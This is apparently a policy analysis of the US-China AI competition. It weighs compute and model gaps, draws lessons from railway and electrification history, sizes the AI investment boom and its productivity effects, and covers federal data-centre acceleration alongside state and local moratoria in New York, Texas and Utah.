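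Distillation would help to explain why Chinese models follow so closely without taking the lead, since nobody can copy a model's answers before the model exists. But Chan thinks it can improve a model only to a limited extent. He points out that Chinese laboratories publish genuine advances that American researchers recognise. DeepSeek, for example, developed a way for a model to search a long text with less computation, and Z.ai has adopted it. Public evidence does not show how much of the gap Chinese laboratories have closed through distillation and how much through their own research. American companies have an obvious reason to stress distillation, since it involves cheating.

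A large compute gap limits how much AI a country can use more than it limits the quality of its best model. RAND made this point in 2025, arguing that total compute would give America an advantage even if Chinese models caught up. With equally good models and nine times the compute, America could run about nine times as many AI workers in its companies, laboratories and armed forces. China's government seems to want adoption above all, so having less compute is a more serious handicap for it than being three months behind on benchmarks.

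The model gap could also widen as AI does more of the research, because research would then depend less on scarce human talent and more on the number of chips available to run AI researchers. Anthropic thinks America could build a lead of 12 to 24 months if it blocked smuggling, offshore training and distillation. Parrack instead concludes from the same compute advantage that America has room to slow its frontier research somewhat. So far, releases from Moonshot, the leading Chinese developer, do not show a widening gap. Its Kimi K3 was 95 days behind the best closed models when its weights came out, and K3's successor was 64 days behind.

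## The comparison with railways, electricity and earlier industrial revolutions

If compute matters mainly because it lets a country use more AI, the best precedents may be technologies that whole economies had to learn to use, such as steam power, railways and electricity. US and Chinese officials refer to these technologies.

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) predicted an industrial revolution, an information revolution and a renaissance "all at once", and called the opportunity "ours to seize, or to lose". In a set of endorsements published by the White House, *Wide Acclaim for President Trump's Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025), Mike Wirth, who runs the oil company Chevron, said that America had "triumphed in every industrial era" and could do it again. In testimony to a Senate committee, *AI and the American Dream*, Feith (2026) spoke of an "AI industrial revolution"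 and argued that America had to win the race with China, mainly by protecting its lead in compute.

In a newspaper article that Transformer quotes, China's main economic planning agency also likened AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet when describing how AI would drive economic and social development. This fits the government's emphasis on adoption.

The comparison alone doesn't imply that one country will win. Britain industrialised first, but Germany, the United States and Japan later grew rich with much the same machines. A politician who uses the comparison to argue that countries are in a race also needs a theory of how new technology shifts power between them.

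### Leading a new industry or spreading a technology

According to leading-sector theory, power shifts to the country that dominates the most important new industries, because its companies earn monopoly profits, reinvest them and stay ahead. The IMF (2024) credits historians such as Paul Kennedy with making this theory popular.

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* that the advantage goes to the country that spreads a general-purpose technology most widely through its economy, regardless of which country invented it. General-purpose technologies, of which electricity is the standard example, keep improving, have uses in most industries and lead to further inventions.

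Drezner, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Jeffrey Ding’s Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, discuss his three main historical cases:

| Period | Leader in important new industries | Country that gained most | Ding's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| First industrial revolution | Britain, in textiles and steam | Britain | Mechanics and engineers spread machinery through many trades |
| Second industrial revolution | Germany, in chemicals | United States | Machine tools and interchangeable parts spread through manufacturing |
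| Computers, late 20th century | Japan, in consumer electronics | United States | Computers spread faster and more widely through the economy |

Britain's success fits both theories, so the German and Japanese cases are better tests. Both countries led industries thought to be decisive, but neither overtook the United States.

David Kang, one of the book's reviewers, thinks a simpler explanation is that Japan had too few people to match the American economy. Ding replies that Japanese GDP reached 71% of America's in the early 1990s. That figure probably exaggerates the size of Japan's economy, because the yen was very strong. Ding also says that Japan had about half as many people as America and at most 85% of its GDP per person, which together imply an economy at most a little over 40% as large. By 1900 the United States also had more people than Germany or Britain, so population could explain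 part of both American successes, but not Britain's early lead over France, which had a much larger population.

Two other reviewers, Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen, object that Ding does not specify in advance which institutions spread technology well, so someone applying his theory might conclude that a country had good institutions simply because it succeeded. These objections are serious for a theory built on a few cases, although Ding also tested it statistically on a larger group of countries. His evidence more strongly supports the claim that dominating a new industry is not enough for a country to succeed than the claim that adoption always determines success.

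The two theories suggest different budgets. Suppose a government has $10 billion to spend on AI. If it accepts leading-sector theory, it might pay for a quarter of a one-gigawatt data centre, fund elite researchers and try to stop their discoveries from reaching rivals. If it accepts Ding's theory, it might train 500,000 engineers, technicians and managers to use AI in ordinary businesses, at $20,000 each. Mechanics' institutes did similar work in Britain's industrial revolution by holding evening lectures.

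Ding acknowledges that training programmes are harder to defend politically because their benefits are spread thinly across many people. A data centre subsidy has a few beneficiaries who will lobby for it. Daniel Drezner, another reviewer, adds that the benefits of wide adoption may arrive decades later, after the politicians who funded it have left office.

Ding concluded in his book that the United States was better placed than China to spread AI skills through its economy. If he is right, the United States may have an important advantage that does not depend on having the best model.

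### Britain's railway mania

Early British railways paid good dividends, and in the mid-1840s investors rushed to finance more. Parliament had to approve each line, and in 1846 alone it authorised more than 4,500 miles, over twice the length of the 1843 network.

Investors could buy shares by paying only a small part of the price upfront. Someone who bought a £50 share might pay £5 immediately and owe the other £45, which the company could demand as it built the line. Share prices roughly doubled between 1843 and the summer of 1845, then began to fall. But companies had already started building, so they kept demanding money from shareholders for years after the boom ended.

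Spending on railway construction peaked in 1847 at about £44 million, or roughly 7% of Britain's GDP. An equal share of American GDP today would be more than $2 trillion a year. By 1850 railway shares had lost about two thirds of their peak value, not counting dividends.

The country still gained a railway network, which grew from about 2,000 miles at the end of 1843 to about 6,000 in 1850. Companies never built many of the authorised lines, and some of the lines they built duplicated one another. The iron rails wore out, but the bridges, tunnels and cuttings lasted for generations. The economic historian Gary Hawke later estimated that by 1865 railways were saving England and Wales up to about a tenth of national income, compared with moving the same people and goods by other means.

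Investors therefore lost a lot of money on something that benefited the country. This is the best historical argument for tolerating an investment bubble, but it holds only if the assets are still useful when demand catches up.

Britain developed railway technology first, but the benefits spread to other countries. British engineers and contractors built railways abroad, and British factories exported locomotives. By 1860 the United States had about 30,000 miles of track, roughly three times as much as Britain, and these railways benefited American farmers and manufacturers.

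### Why electricity took decades to pay off

Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882, but American factories gained little from electricity until the 1920s. The economic historian Paul David explained the delay in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), an article about why computers had not yet raised productivity.

A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned long overhead shafts. Belts connected the shafts to the machines, so owners crowded the machines around the shafts, often on several floors. When owners first bought electric motors, many used one to turn the old shafts. They saved some fuel but kept the same building and way of working.

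The large gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor. They could then arrange machines in the order the work was done, build lighter, single-story factories, and stop one machine without stopping the rest. But a company whose old factory was still in good condition had little reason to demolish it, and architects, engineers and managers needed years to learn how to design and run the new ones.

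Electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899 and did not pass half until around 1920. Over the following decade, annual productivity growth in manufacturing was about five percentage points higher than in the previous decade, after allowing for the labour and capital used. David attributed about half of this acceleration to the spread of electric motors. That half, about 2.5 percentage points a year, would raise output from the same labour and capital by about 28% over ten years.

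David calculated a statistical association, so other changes in 1920s factories may account for some of the gain. His explanation for the delay is still convincing because he identifies what owners had to change and why they waited.

Many companies that use AI today resemble the factories that attached an electric motor to an old shaft. An insurer might use a model to summarise claims, then pass them to the same staff for the same approvals. It would probably save more by redesigning the whole process, but it would have to retrain people, change its software and decide who is responsible for mistakes.

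### How large the AI boom is

*The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) puts American spending on data centres and the equipment inside them at about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of GDP. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) estimates that planned construction would require $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032, an average of 3.63% of GDP a year. The table compares these figures with Van Nieuwerburgh's estimates for earlier American booms and with the peak of Britain's railway mania.

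| Investment boom | Share of GDP | Period measured |
|---|---|---|
| British railways | about 7% | Peak year, 1847 |
| American railways | 2.2% | Yearly average, 1870–90 |
| American electrification | about 0.5% | Yearly average |
| American telecoms and fibre | about 1.1% | Yearly average |
| American AI construction and equipment | about 2.5% | Current rate, 2026 |
| American AI scenario | 3.63% | Yearly average, 2025–32 |

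The present boom is very large by American standards, but Britain spent more relative to its economy in 1847. The historical shares are uncertain. In his March 2026 draft, Van Nieuwerburgh put American electrification at 1.1%, about twice his later figure.

Greenstein (2026), in *The 3 Percent Data Center Scenario Is Not a Forecast*, warns against treating the AI projection as a prediction. The projection is what the listed projects would cost if companies completed them, and a newer draft has reduced the total to nearly $9 trillion, or 3.2% of GDP a year. Greenstein considers half of that plausible. That would average 1.6% of GDP a year, well below Furman's figure for 2026, so spending might have to fall considerably. The two measures may not match exactly, because Furman's includes computers and communications equipment that companies would have bought without an AI boom.

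Spending of 2.5% of GDP has raised GDP by less than 2.5%. Furman counted only the spending above its 2015–22 trend, which had reached 1.3% of GDP by the third quarter of 2026. He assumed that 75% of this extra spending went on imports, which add nothing to American GDP, leaving a contribution of about 0.3% of GDP. The Federal Reserve's economic model, which also accounts for interest rates and other reactions, gave about the same result.

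Rising AI share prices have also encouraged spending elsewhere. Together with the construction, they have raised GDP by about 0.6%, or roughly $190 billion a year.

Private investment outside data centres, computers and communications equipment fell from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%. Construction spending on factories fell by 22% over the past year, after adjusting for costs. AI is probably not the only reason, but its demand for builders, electrical equipment and loans could make it harder for other industries to invest. That would be damaging if Ding is right that adoption matters most.

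These figures provide an argument against slowing AI that doesn't depend on China. Martin warns in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that any decision that hurts the leading AI companies commercially would probably affect the whole American economy. In Furman's simulation, if the construction boom ended and the gains in AI shares disappeared, growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the first year and a quarter of a point lower in the second. That would be a noticeable loss but not a recession, though Furman stresses that his result comes from a single model.

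### What has happened to productivity

A temporary rise in construction cannot make a country permanently richer unless people use what was built to produce more. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in American businesses outside farming was 2.1% higher than a year earlier, close to the average annual growth since the Second World War. Furman sees signs that AI is raising productivity, but calls them "debatable and not large".

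Federal Reserve staff economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) similarly found, in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, that AI's effect on national productivity appeared small and that the causes of the recent improvement mostly predated generative AI. Most companies were using AI lightly or not at all. CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* casts more doubt on the improvement itself, which disappears after adjusting for how intensively companies used their workers and equipment. It also finds that current data look nothing like those from the internet boom.

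Productivity could still rise later, as it did after electrification, and Carollo and colleagues think that AI will probably have large and lasting effects. But David's history cannot show that a disappointing technology will eventually succeed. Many never do, and economists write about those less often.

### What remains when the chips are old

Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that a one-gigawatt AI campus costs about $41 billion, with roughly $28 billion going on chips and other computing equipment and $13 billion on the building and its power supply. If the equipment lasts five years, replacing it costs the owner an average of $5.6 billion a year. If the owner stops replacing it, what remains after ten years is mainly the building, the grid connection and the substations, which made up about a third of the original cost.

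Old chips can remain useful when computing power is scarce, so five years may be too low an estimate of their useful life. But a chip made in 2026, unlike a railway tunnel, is unlikely to still be useful if demand takes 20 years to arrive. If companies adopt AI as slowly as factories adopted electricity, they will use later generations of chips for most of the productive work. The power lines and buildings are more like Britain's railways, as long as they suit later equipment.

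Some lenders assume that data centres will have a long life. Meta moved a $30 billion data centre project called Hyperion into a joint venture, which borrowed $27 billion, repayable by 2049. Van Nieuwerburgh explains that Meta leases the site for four years at a time and can leave at each renewal, but if it leaves and the site sells for less than a guaranteed amount, it must cover the shortfall. The lenders therefore have more protection than railway shareholders had, as long as Meta can pay.

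Meta and the other large technology companies also have more money than the railway promoters had. Even so, five of them expect to spend more than $800 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026, which for the first time exceeds the cash their businesses generate. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter argue that the companies risk bankruptcy unless expected profits grow to match their spending.

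*The AI spending boom terrifies me* (Ahamed, 2026) compares the boom with American railway building in the 1870s, which reached a similar share of GDP and ended in a financial crash. A crash now could stop construction for years, even though AI would remain useful, as railways did. A country that had relied on heavy spending to stay ahead would then lose some of its advantage.

### Whether early building brings lasting gains

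The history offers only limited support for claim 4, that more building and spending secures the lead, as an economic argument. Britain gained from building railways early, but later builders gained too. A country that began electrifying its factories in 1905 would have missed very little of the productivity boom of the 1920s.

Followers in AI also benefit from falling costs. Carollo and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms make models three times as efficient each year. At that rate, a country that waited two years would need only a ninth as much computing to match today's models. It would lose two years of use, and the leader would have better models by then, but it would avoid paying for the most expensive version of the technology.

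The United States also keeps less of the income from construction than Victorian Britain did. Britain made most of its own rails and locomotives, whereas Furman assumes that about 90% of the extra American spending on computers goes to imports. American companies such as Nvidia design many of the chips and earn large profits from them, but much of the manufacturing income goes abroad.

Early spending can produce a lasting national advantage only if some of the benefit remains after the first chips are obsolete. Workers might learn skills that are hard to copy, or companies might win customers who stay with them. The leader might also use its AI to develop better AI, as in some of Sytsma's simulations. These gains depend on what people do with the computers as well as how many they install.

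AI might also spread much faster than electricity. A company can start using a new model on the day of its release, without first designing a new factory, and AI agents may be able to do some of the reorganising themselves. Wei and Solingen ask whether AI differs from earlier technologies because it replaces workers unusually quickly and could drive its own spread. If so, adoption would itself require huge numbers of chips, and a country without them could not catch up simply by training engineers.

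This is the best economic case for building early. If it is right, the American lead in compute would be very valuable, but the productivity data do not yet show it happening. If adoption remains slow, American companies will have replaced many of today's chips before most businesses have learned to use them well.

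## American data centres: federal acceleration and local halts

President Trump has treated building AI infrastructure as urgent since he returned to office. On 20 January 2025 he declared a national energy emergency, partly because he thought America needed more electricity to stay ahead in technology. The next day, at the White House, the heads of OpenAI, Oracle and the Japanese investment company SoftBank announced Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion over four years on data centres for OpenAI. Trump called China a competitor and promised to use emergency declarations to help the companies build.

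He had less power over data centres than this promise implied. Companies build most of them on private land with their own money. Local governments decide whether they may build there, and in 2026 many began to refuse. State regulators largely decide who pays for the new power lines.

### What the federal government did

| Measure | Stated reason | Legal power | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
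| Energy emergency, January 2025 | Too little energy for new technology | National Emergencies Act | Faster permits, mainly for fuels and mines |
| Stargate, January 2025 | Keep AI investment in America | None, as the money is private | One site running in Texas, others under construction |
| Permitting order, July 2025 | Widen the American lead in technology | President's authority over federal agencies | Easier federal permits, which many data centres do not need |
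| Federal land, from April 2025 | Win the race for AI | Energy Department's power to lease its land | Four sites chosen, with a target of running by the end of 2027 |
| Orders to power plants, from May 2025 | Prevent power shortages | Federal Power Act, section 202(c) | Roughly 4 gigawatts of old plants kept open in 2025 |
| Grid connection proposal, October 2025 | Connect large users faster | Department of Energy Organization Act, section 403 | Too recent to have powered a large new site |

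The emergency let agencies shorten environmental reviews. In May 2025 the Interior Department approved a uranium and vanadium mine in Utah after an 11-day review. But Trump left wind and solar power out of the emergency's definition of energy. Both are among the fastest sources to build, and together they make up most of China's new capacity, so the omission is hard to justify as part of a race.

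One of the three parts of "Winning the Race", the AI Action Plan, covered construction and contrasted a stagnant American grid with China's rapid expansion. On the day the White House published the plan, Trump signed an order to speed up permits for data centres that need more than 100 megawatts of new power, and for the power plants and lines that serve them. He told agencies to exempt such projects from detailed environmental review where the law allowed.

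Federal law requires those reviews only when a federal agency makes a decision about a project, such as whether to fund it or let it fill a wetland. A company that builds on dry farmland with its own money may not need any such decision. The order probably helps gas pipelines and long power lines more than data centres themselves.

The federal government has more control over data centres built on its own land. A few days before he left office, President Joe Biden ordered agencies to lease federal sites for AI data centres, and Trump replaced the order but kept the plan to lease land. Energy Secretary Chris Wright said in April 2025 that "the global race for AI dominance is the next Manhattan project". One of the four sites his department chose is Oak Ridge, where the Manhattan Project enriched uranium. Private developers, rather than the government, are to pay for the new buildings.

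Wright also ordered old power plants to stay open past their planned closure dates. The first was Campbell, a coal plant in Michigan that its owner had planned to close in May 2025. Each order lasts up to 90 days, but Wright can renew it. By the end of the year he had issued similar orders in Pennsylvania, Washington, Indiana and Colorado. The Colorado unit was broken when its order arrived, so its owners had to repair it. Campbell's owner reported a net cost of $80 million by the end of September 2025, which customers in 11 states have to cover. The orders preserve existing capacity and treat data centres like any other customer.

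The last measure could eventually matter more. In October 2025 Wright asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees the high-voltage grid, to write national rules for connecting any customer that needs more than 20 megawatts. He wanted faster treatment for data centres that agree to cut their use when power is short. These data centres can connect before the grid has enough capacity to supply them on the few hottest and coldest days of the year. State regulators objected that connecting customers is their job.

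### What Stargate has built

The Stargate joint venture started slowly. heise's *OpenAI, Oracle and Meta in the race for the largest gigawatt supercomputers* reported that the venture had yet to sign a contract, and that Oracle and OpenAI were building without SoftBank. Their first site, in Abilene, Texas, owed little to Trump's announcement, because the developer, Crusoe, had started work there in June 2024.

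Abilene is now one of the largest AI data centres in the world. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* estimates that by 1 November 2026 it had 824 megawatts of power for its computers and the computing power of about a million H100s, at a cost of $31.2 billion. That is more than 12 times the estimate for Huawei's Horinger site.

The developers missed several of their own dates. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) put Abilene's running capacity at 0.6 gigawatts in mid-April, but Epoch AI halved the figure within days because a post by Oracle implied that much less was running (Epoch AI's *Changelog*). Power and cooling faults shut the site for days at a time during its first winter, and two buildings due in March were still not running in June (Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*). These delays came from engineering and construction, since Texas had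 not yet paused any projects.

Besides Abilene, Stargate had six American sites under construction in April, and Epoch AI expects the seven together to exceed 9 gigawatts by 2029. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* records that the second Texas site had no computers running in July. Abilene's cost is about 6% of the promised $500 billion, though companies have also spent heavily on the unfinished sites.

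### Stratos, from the race argument to a gas pipeline

A project in Utah shows how people use the race argument in local decisions. On 24 April 2026, the board of the state's Military Installation Development Authority (MIDA), which develops land around military sites, considered an agreement for a data centre complex called Stratos. Its developer is a company led by Kevin O'Leary, a Canadian investor known from the television programme *Shark Tank*. He told the board that the project would show Americans "what it takes to compete with the Chinese", according to the local radio station KPCW (2026). The board's chair, Stuart Adams, who is also president of the state senate, said that "the country that controls AI will control the world". The board approved the agreement.

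Adams was making claim 2 and O'Leary claim 4. Neither claim is a reason to build in this valley, north of the Great Salt Lake. MIDA officials told Grist, an environmental news site, that O'Leary chose the valley because a gas pipeline runs through it.

Stratos would cover 40,000 acres of private land and 1,200 acres of military and state land. It could eventually use 9 gigawatts, more than twice Utah's current average of about 4, according to Tom's Hardware's *New AI data center in Utah will generate and consume more than*. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that an AI campus costs $41 billion a gigawatt. At that rate, the full 9 gigawatts would cost about $370 billion, so O'Leary would need very large technology companies as tenants. He plans to start with about 3 gigawatts and generate the power on site from gas. Generating power on site should protect Utah households from paying for new power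 lines, but it concentrates the pollution in one place.

O'Leary also valued the site for a legal designation that he said "can accelerate permitting" (WNYC's *The small Utah county fighting a massive data center*). Early approvals came quickly. On 4 May the three county commissioners voted unanimously for the deal while hundreds of people chanted "Shame!" (Oil & Gas Watch's *Rural Utah officials approve DC-sized gas power and data center complex* (2026)). But two weeks later, Knox and Cabrera (2026) reported in *Renderings show vision for massive data center proposed in Utah* that the design was not final and that the remaining permits could take years.

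MIDA cut the project's energy tax from 6% to 0.5% and agreed to return 80% of its property tax, according to HostingAdvice's *Why This Shark Tank Star Wants to Build a Massive Data Center*. If the first 3 gigawatts ran all year and the energy were worth $50 a megawatt-hour, the lower energy tax would save the developer about $72 million a year. Utah would lose that money only if O'Leary would have built there without the tax cut, which seems possible given how much he wanted the pipeline.

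Truthdig's *A Massive AI Data Center Transforms Rural Utah* cites reports that Stratos would increase the state's emissions by 50%. This is plausible for the full project, because efficient gas plants producing 9 gigawatts all year would emit about 32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, and Utah's energy use now emits roughly 60 million. Residents also worry about local heat and the use of water for cooling while the Great Salt Lake is already shrinking (Fortune (2026)).

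Utah expects Stratos to bring thousands of construction jobs, permanent careers and long-term tax revenue, according to the Governor's Office's *FAQ on Stratos Project*. Even a fifth of the property tax on such a large project could transform a rural county's budget. These benefits are a serious argument for Stratos that does not depend on competition with China. O'Leary is also developing a $70 billion data centre in Canada, so he does not seem to think the computers have to be in America.

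### The dispute over bills, water, noise and taxes

People who live near data centres usually complain first about their electricity bills. The best evidence for their complaint comes from PJM, which runs the grid for all or part of 13 states, including Virginia. PJM holds auctions to pay power plants to be available in future years. When expected demand rises faster than supply, the price goes up for everyone, including households that use no more than before. PJM's independent monitor attributed $9.3 billion, or 63%, of the cost of the 2025–26 auction to data centres, including some that did not exist yet.

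Data centres can also lower other customers' electricity bills. Much of a grid's cost is fixed, so a large customer that pays its full share leaves less for everyone else to pay. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle found that states where electricity demand grew fastest between 2019 and 2024 generally had smaller price increases. The effect on bills depends on whether the area has spare power and how regulators divide the costs. In November 2026 Democrats won control of Georgia's utility commission for the first time since 1996, after campaigns about data centres' effect on power bills, according to *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026).

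In Roll Call's *Trump-Xi summit underscores risk of outright data center bans* (2026), former senators Saxby Chambliss (Republican, Georgia) and Kent Conrad (Democrat, North Dakota) respond to many of the complaints about data centres. On energy bills, they cite the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, in which companies promised to cover the extra energy costs their data centres cause. The promise is useful, but it protects customers better when a state commission writes it into the company's rates.

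On water, Chambliss and Conrad point to closed-loop cooling, which recirculates water instead of evaporating it and can cut freshwater use by up to 70%. OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* describes such a system at Abilene. But closed loops often need more electricity, and power stations use water too. The Berkeley laboratory estimated that American data centres directly consumed about 17 billion gallons in 2023, and that generating their electricity consumed about 12 times as much. Location matters more than the national total, because a site that causes no difficulty beside the Great Lakes could be a serious burden in a desert.

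Noise is the most local complaint. Cooling fans run day and night, and sites that generate their own power also have noise from turbines. Distance and sound barriers reduce it, so noise is a better argument for strict siting rules than for a state-wide ban.

Tax breaks may be the hardest to defend. Good Jobs First, a group that tracks subsidies, projects that the Texas sales tax exemption for data centres will cost about $3.3 billion. A community organiser told Ruddock that rural Texans noticed the state finding billions for data centres while it closed their schools. Chambliss and Conrad reply that the boom has helped create hundreds of thousands of construction jobs since 2023. But construction workers move on when a data centre is finished, and it then employs few people for its cost.

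State legislators have become less keen to subsidise data centres. Incentives featured in about 32% of the data centre bills that Bernard reviewed in 2025, but only 11% of those for the 2026 sessions (Bernard, 2026, *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge*).

### The terms of New York's halt

A data centre halt is a temporary state or local ban on building new data centres. One of New York's two versions is a bill that would impose a one-year ban on new permits for data centres with a peak load above 20 megawatts. The legislature passed it on 4 June 2026, by 44–16 in the Senate and 102–39 in the Assembly, according to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium*. The bill would also require a public hearing before any later permit (New York State Senate, *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Passes Data Center Moratorium*). It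 had not yet reached Governor Kathy Hochul on 2 December (Dalban, 2026, *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far*).

The halt in force is narrower. Hochul imposed it on 14 July through Executive Order 62, which applies to data centres that can use at least 50 megawatts. *New York Enacts First Statewide Moratorium on Data Centers*, by the law firm Beveridge & Diamond, sets out its terms. The state's environmental department has to stop work on most permit applications that were incomplete on that date. Applications already complete by then can proceed, and local governments can still issue their own permits. The order exempts data centres used mainly for manufacturing, research, education or medical care.

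New York's order has no fixed deadline (Foley & Lardner, *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting*, 2026). The one-year length given in many news reports was Hochul's estimate. The halt ends when the state's utility department submits its findings and a final study of how data centres affect the environment (DLA Piper, 2026). The department must also hold a conference on grid connections by the end of 2026 and publish proposals by 12 February 2027, but these dates belong to a related proceeding and do not end the halt (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause*, 2026).

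### Texas, local bans and the November elections

Texas was the next large state to act. On 3 August Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican, ordered an audit of every data centre seeking to join the state's main grid and stopped further approvals until the audit was complete. "Texans must come first," he wrote, according to E&E News' *Texas governor puts data center grid approvals on hold*. The audit covers developers' water use, tax breaks, cooling and ownership. The order does not ban construction or apply to projects outside the main grid (Bavto, 2026, *Texas Grid Audit Pauses New Data Center Approvals Across ERCOT*).

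Developers had asked to connect 474 gigawatts to the Texas grid, more than five times the highest demand it has met, and about 90% of this was for data centres (Foley & Lardner, *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections*, 2026). At $41 billion a gigawatt, the data centres alone would cost about $17.5 trillion, more than half of American GDP, so most of them cannot be serious plans. The grid operator, ERCOT, had already called its own demand forecasts wrong because so many developers applied too early (Cobler, *As data centers seek to tap Texas’ energy*, 2026). An audit that removed speculative requests could therefore help serious projects connect sooner.

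The research company BloombergNEF estimated that the audit could delay 49.8 gigawatts of projects and cost them up to $15 billion (Patel, 2026, *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*). That is at most about $300 million a gigawatt, less than 1% of the cost per gigawatt of building an AI campus. By 18 November, Texas environmental regulators were reviewing data centre permits again (Rains, 2026, *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*). But Gina Hinojosa, who defeated Abbott that month, wants a halt until the legislature meets in January (Foxhall, 2026, *Under Hinojosa, Texas data center approvals could stay paused*).

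Most halts are local. Chambliss and Conrad counted more than 300 communities in 44 states with halts or bans by September, including a fifth of Georgia's counties. Lansing (2026), in *Can California Pass A Data Center Moratorium?*, gives a figure of nearly 600 local measures, up from 28 a year earlier, but that count includes ordinary regulations. In September the board of Loudoun County, Virginia, the centre of the world's largest data centre market, voted to pause new applications, according to a headline shown with DCD's *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit*.

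Maine almost imposed a halt before New York. Its legislature passed one, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it because it did not exempt a project already under contract (Good Good Good's *New York Governor Kathy Hochul establishes the nation's first statewide moratorium*). Her successor, Hannah Pingree, has called for a pause, as has Georgia's governor-elect, Keisha Lance Bottoms. In November voters in 13 states decided local measures on data centres, and almost everywhere they voted against the centres. In all ten Ohio towns where the campaign group Conserve Ohio backed restrictions, voters approved them. Ruddock cautions that one issue rarely decides a state-wide race, but the local measures were directly about data centres.

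Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill in March 2026 to halt new AI data centres across the country until Congress passes safeguards. The bill has not become law. Lansing expects the next Congress to debate a national halt.

### The argument that halts help Beijing

Chambliss and Conrad call outright bans an "existential threat" to American competitiveness and national security. They warn that China wants an AI industry worth $1.4 trillion and plans to double its data centre capacity by 2030. They say developers should answer residents' honest concerns, but they think governments should speed up permits and grid upgrades instead of banning construction. O'Leary and other investors make the same argument in Fox News' *Kevin O'Leary says US data centers are critical to beating China* (2026).

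The think tank CNAS gives a better reason to worry than the senators or the investors do. A country with more compute can train larger models, run more copies of them and try more experiments, and each advantage helps it gain the next. In *Global Compute and National Security* (2025), CNAS expects this cycle to widen the American lead if current trends continue, but warns that the United States could waste that lead through slow permitting and energy shortages. Other countries with readily available money and energy, and flexible rules, could then build the largest sites.

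Chambliss and Conrad weaken their own case when they write that a ban "does not stop AI from being built" and mainly deprives the community of jobs and tax revenue. China gains nothing if the project moves to another American county. Dorsey and Wagoner (2026, *Slowing data center construction signals the need for pro-growth reforms*) also argue that halts drive projects to friendlier states, such as Texas and Florida. Texas paused its own approvals two weeks after they published. A single halt moves a project, but enough of them could leave developers without good sites.

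Dorsey and Wagoner cite $6.1 billion of Chinese investment in data centres to support the comparison with China. That is a fifth of what Abilene alone has cost, though it probably covers only part of Chinese spending. They also say that Chinese and Russian state media have spread hostility to American data centres. Even if such campaigns reach many people, residents' concerns about their water supply can still be right.

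A project that leaves America does not necessarily help China. CNAS recommends building data centres with Australia and Britain to get around American bottlenecks. Sites in the Gulf carry more risk, and CNAS wants safeguards to keep Gulf states from overtaking America in compute. The harm to America therefore depends on where the project goes and who controls the chips.

### What limits American computing power

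A local halt reduces the total data-centre capacity built nationally only when sites are scarcer than everything else a data centre needs. Suppose manufacturers can supply enough turbines and electrical equipment for 12 gigawatts of data centres a year, and developers have approved sites for 20. If a county refuses 1 gigawatt, the equipment goes to another site and the country still builds 12. The total falls only once refusals exceed 8 gigawatts.

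In 2026 power and equipment were probably scarcer than sites. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in November 2025 that the company might have chips it could not plug in because it lacked finished buildings close to power. In northern Virginia, the utility Dominion had warned that a large new connection could take up to seven years. Developers can avoid the wait by burning gas on site, but then they need turbines. The turbine manufacturer GE Vernova ended 2025 with orders and reservations for about 80 gigawatts of gas turbines, or four years of production at the rate it hoped to reach in 2026.

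Electrical equipment such as transformers is also in short supply, and lifting local bans would not increase that supply. Dorsey and Wagoner cite a Bloomberg report that companies had delayed or cancelled half of planned American data centres. They blame local halts, taxes and the grid, but the Bloomberg article was about the industry's dependence on electrical equipment imported from China.

The supply of chips also limits how much data-centre capacity can be built. If each of the roughly 6 million AI chips that Nvidia is making in 2026 needs 2 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment, a year's production needs about 12 gigawatts, some of it outside America. Money may become a tighter limit, since the largest technology companies now plan to invest more cash than their businesses generate. Federal permits seem to be the least important limit on the data centres themselves, though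 they can still delay the power lines and pipelines that serve them.

Projects are also fairly mobile. When the city council of Tucson, Arizona, rejected a large data centre in 2025, the developer continued with it outside the city limits. Fortune reported that local officials in Saline Township, Michigan, voted against a Stargate site, but that construction began after the township settled a lawsuit brought by the developer and landowners. OpenAI dropped an expansion at Abilene in March 2026, and Microsoft later took the capacity.

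New York's moratorium gives a rough idea of how much data-centre capacity a state can block. By May 2026, developers had asked to connect nearly 12 gigawatts of data centres there, according to Linklaters' *New York becomes first U.S. state to impose a statewide data center*. Much less was close to construction. Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026) puts the affected development at $10 billion. At Van Nieuwerburgh's prices, that would pay for about 0.25 gigawatts if it includes chips, or about 0.8 if it covers only buildings and power supply. Either amount is between 1% and 4% of the average power that all American data centres used in 2024.

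If the halt removed 4% of American developers' compute for a full year and none of it moved elsewhere, their research would be about 2% slower, and they would lose roughly a week. This assumes that research speed scales with the square root of compute, which fits Parrack's estimate. The best Chinese models are three to seven months behind.

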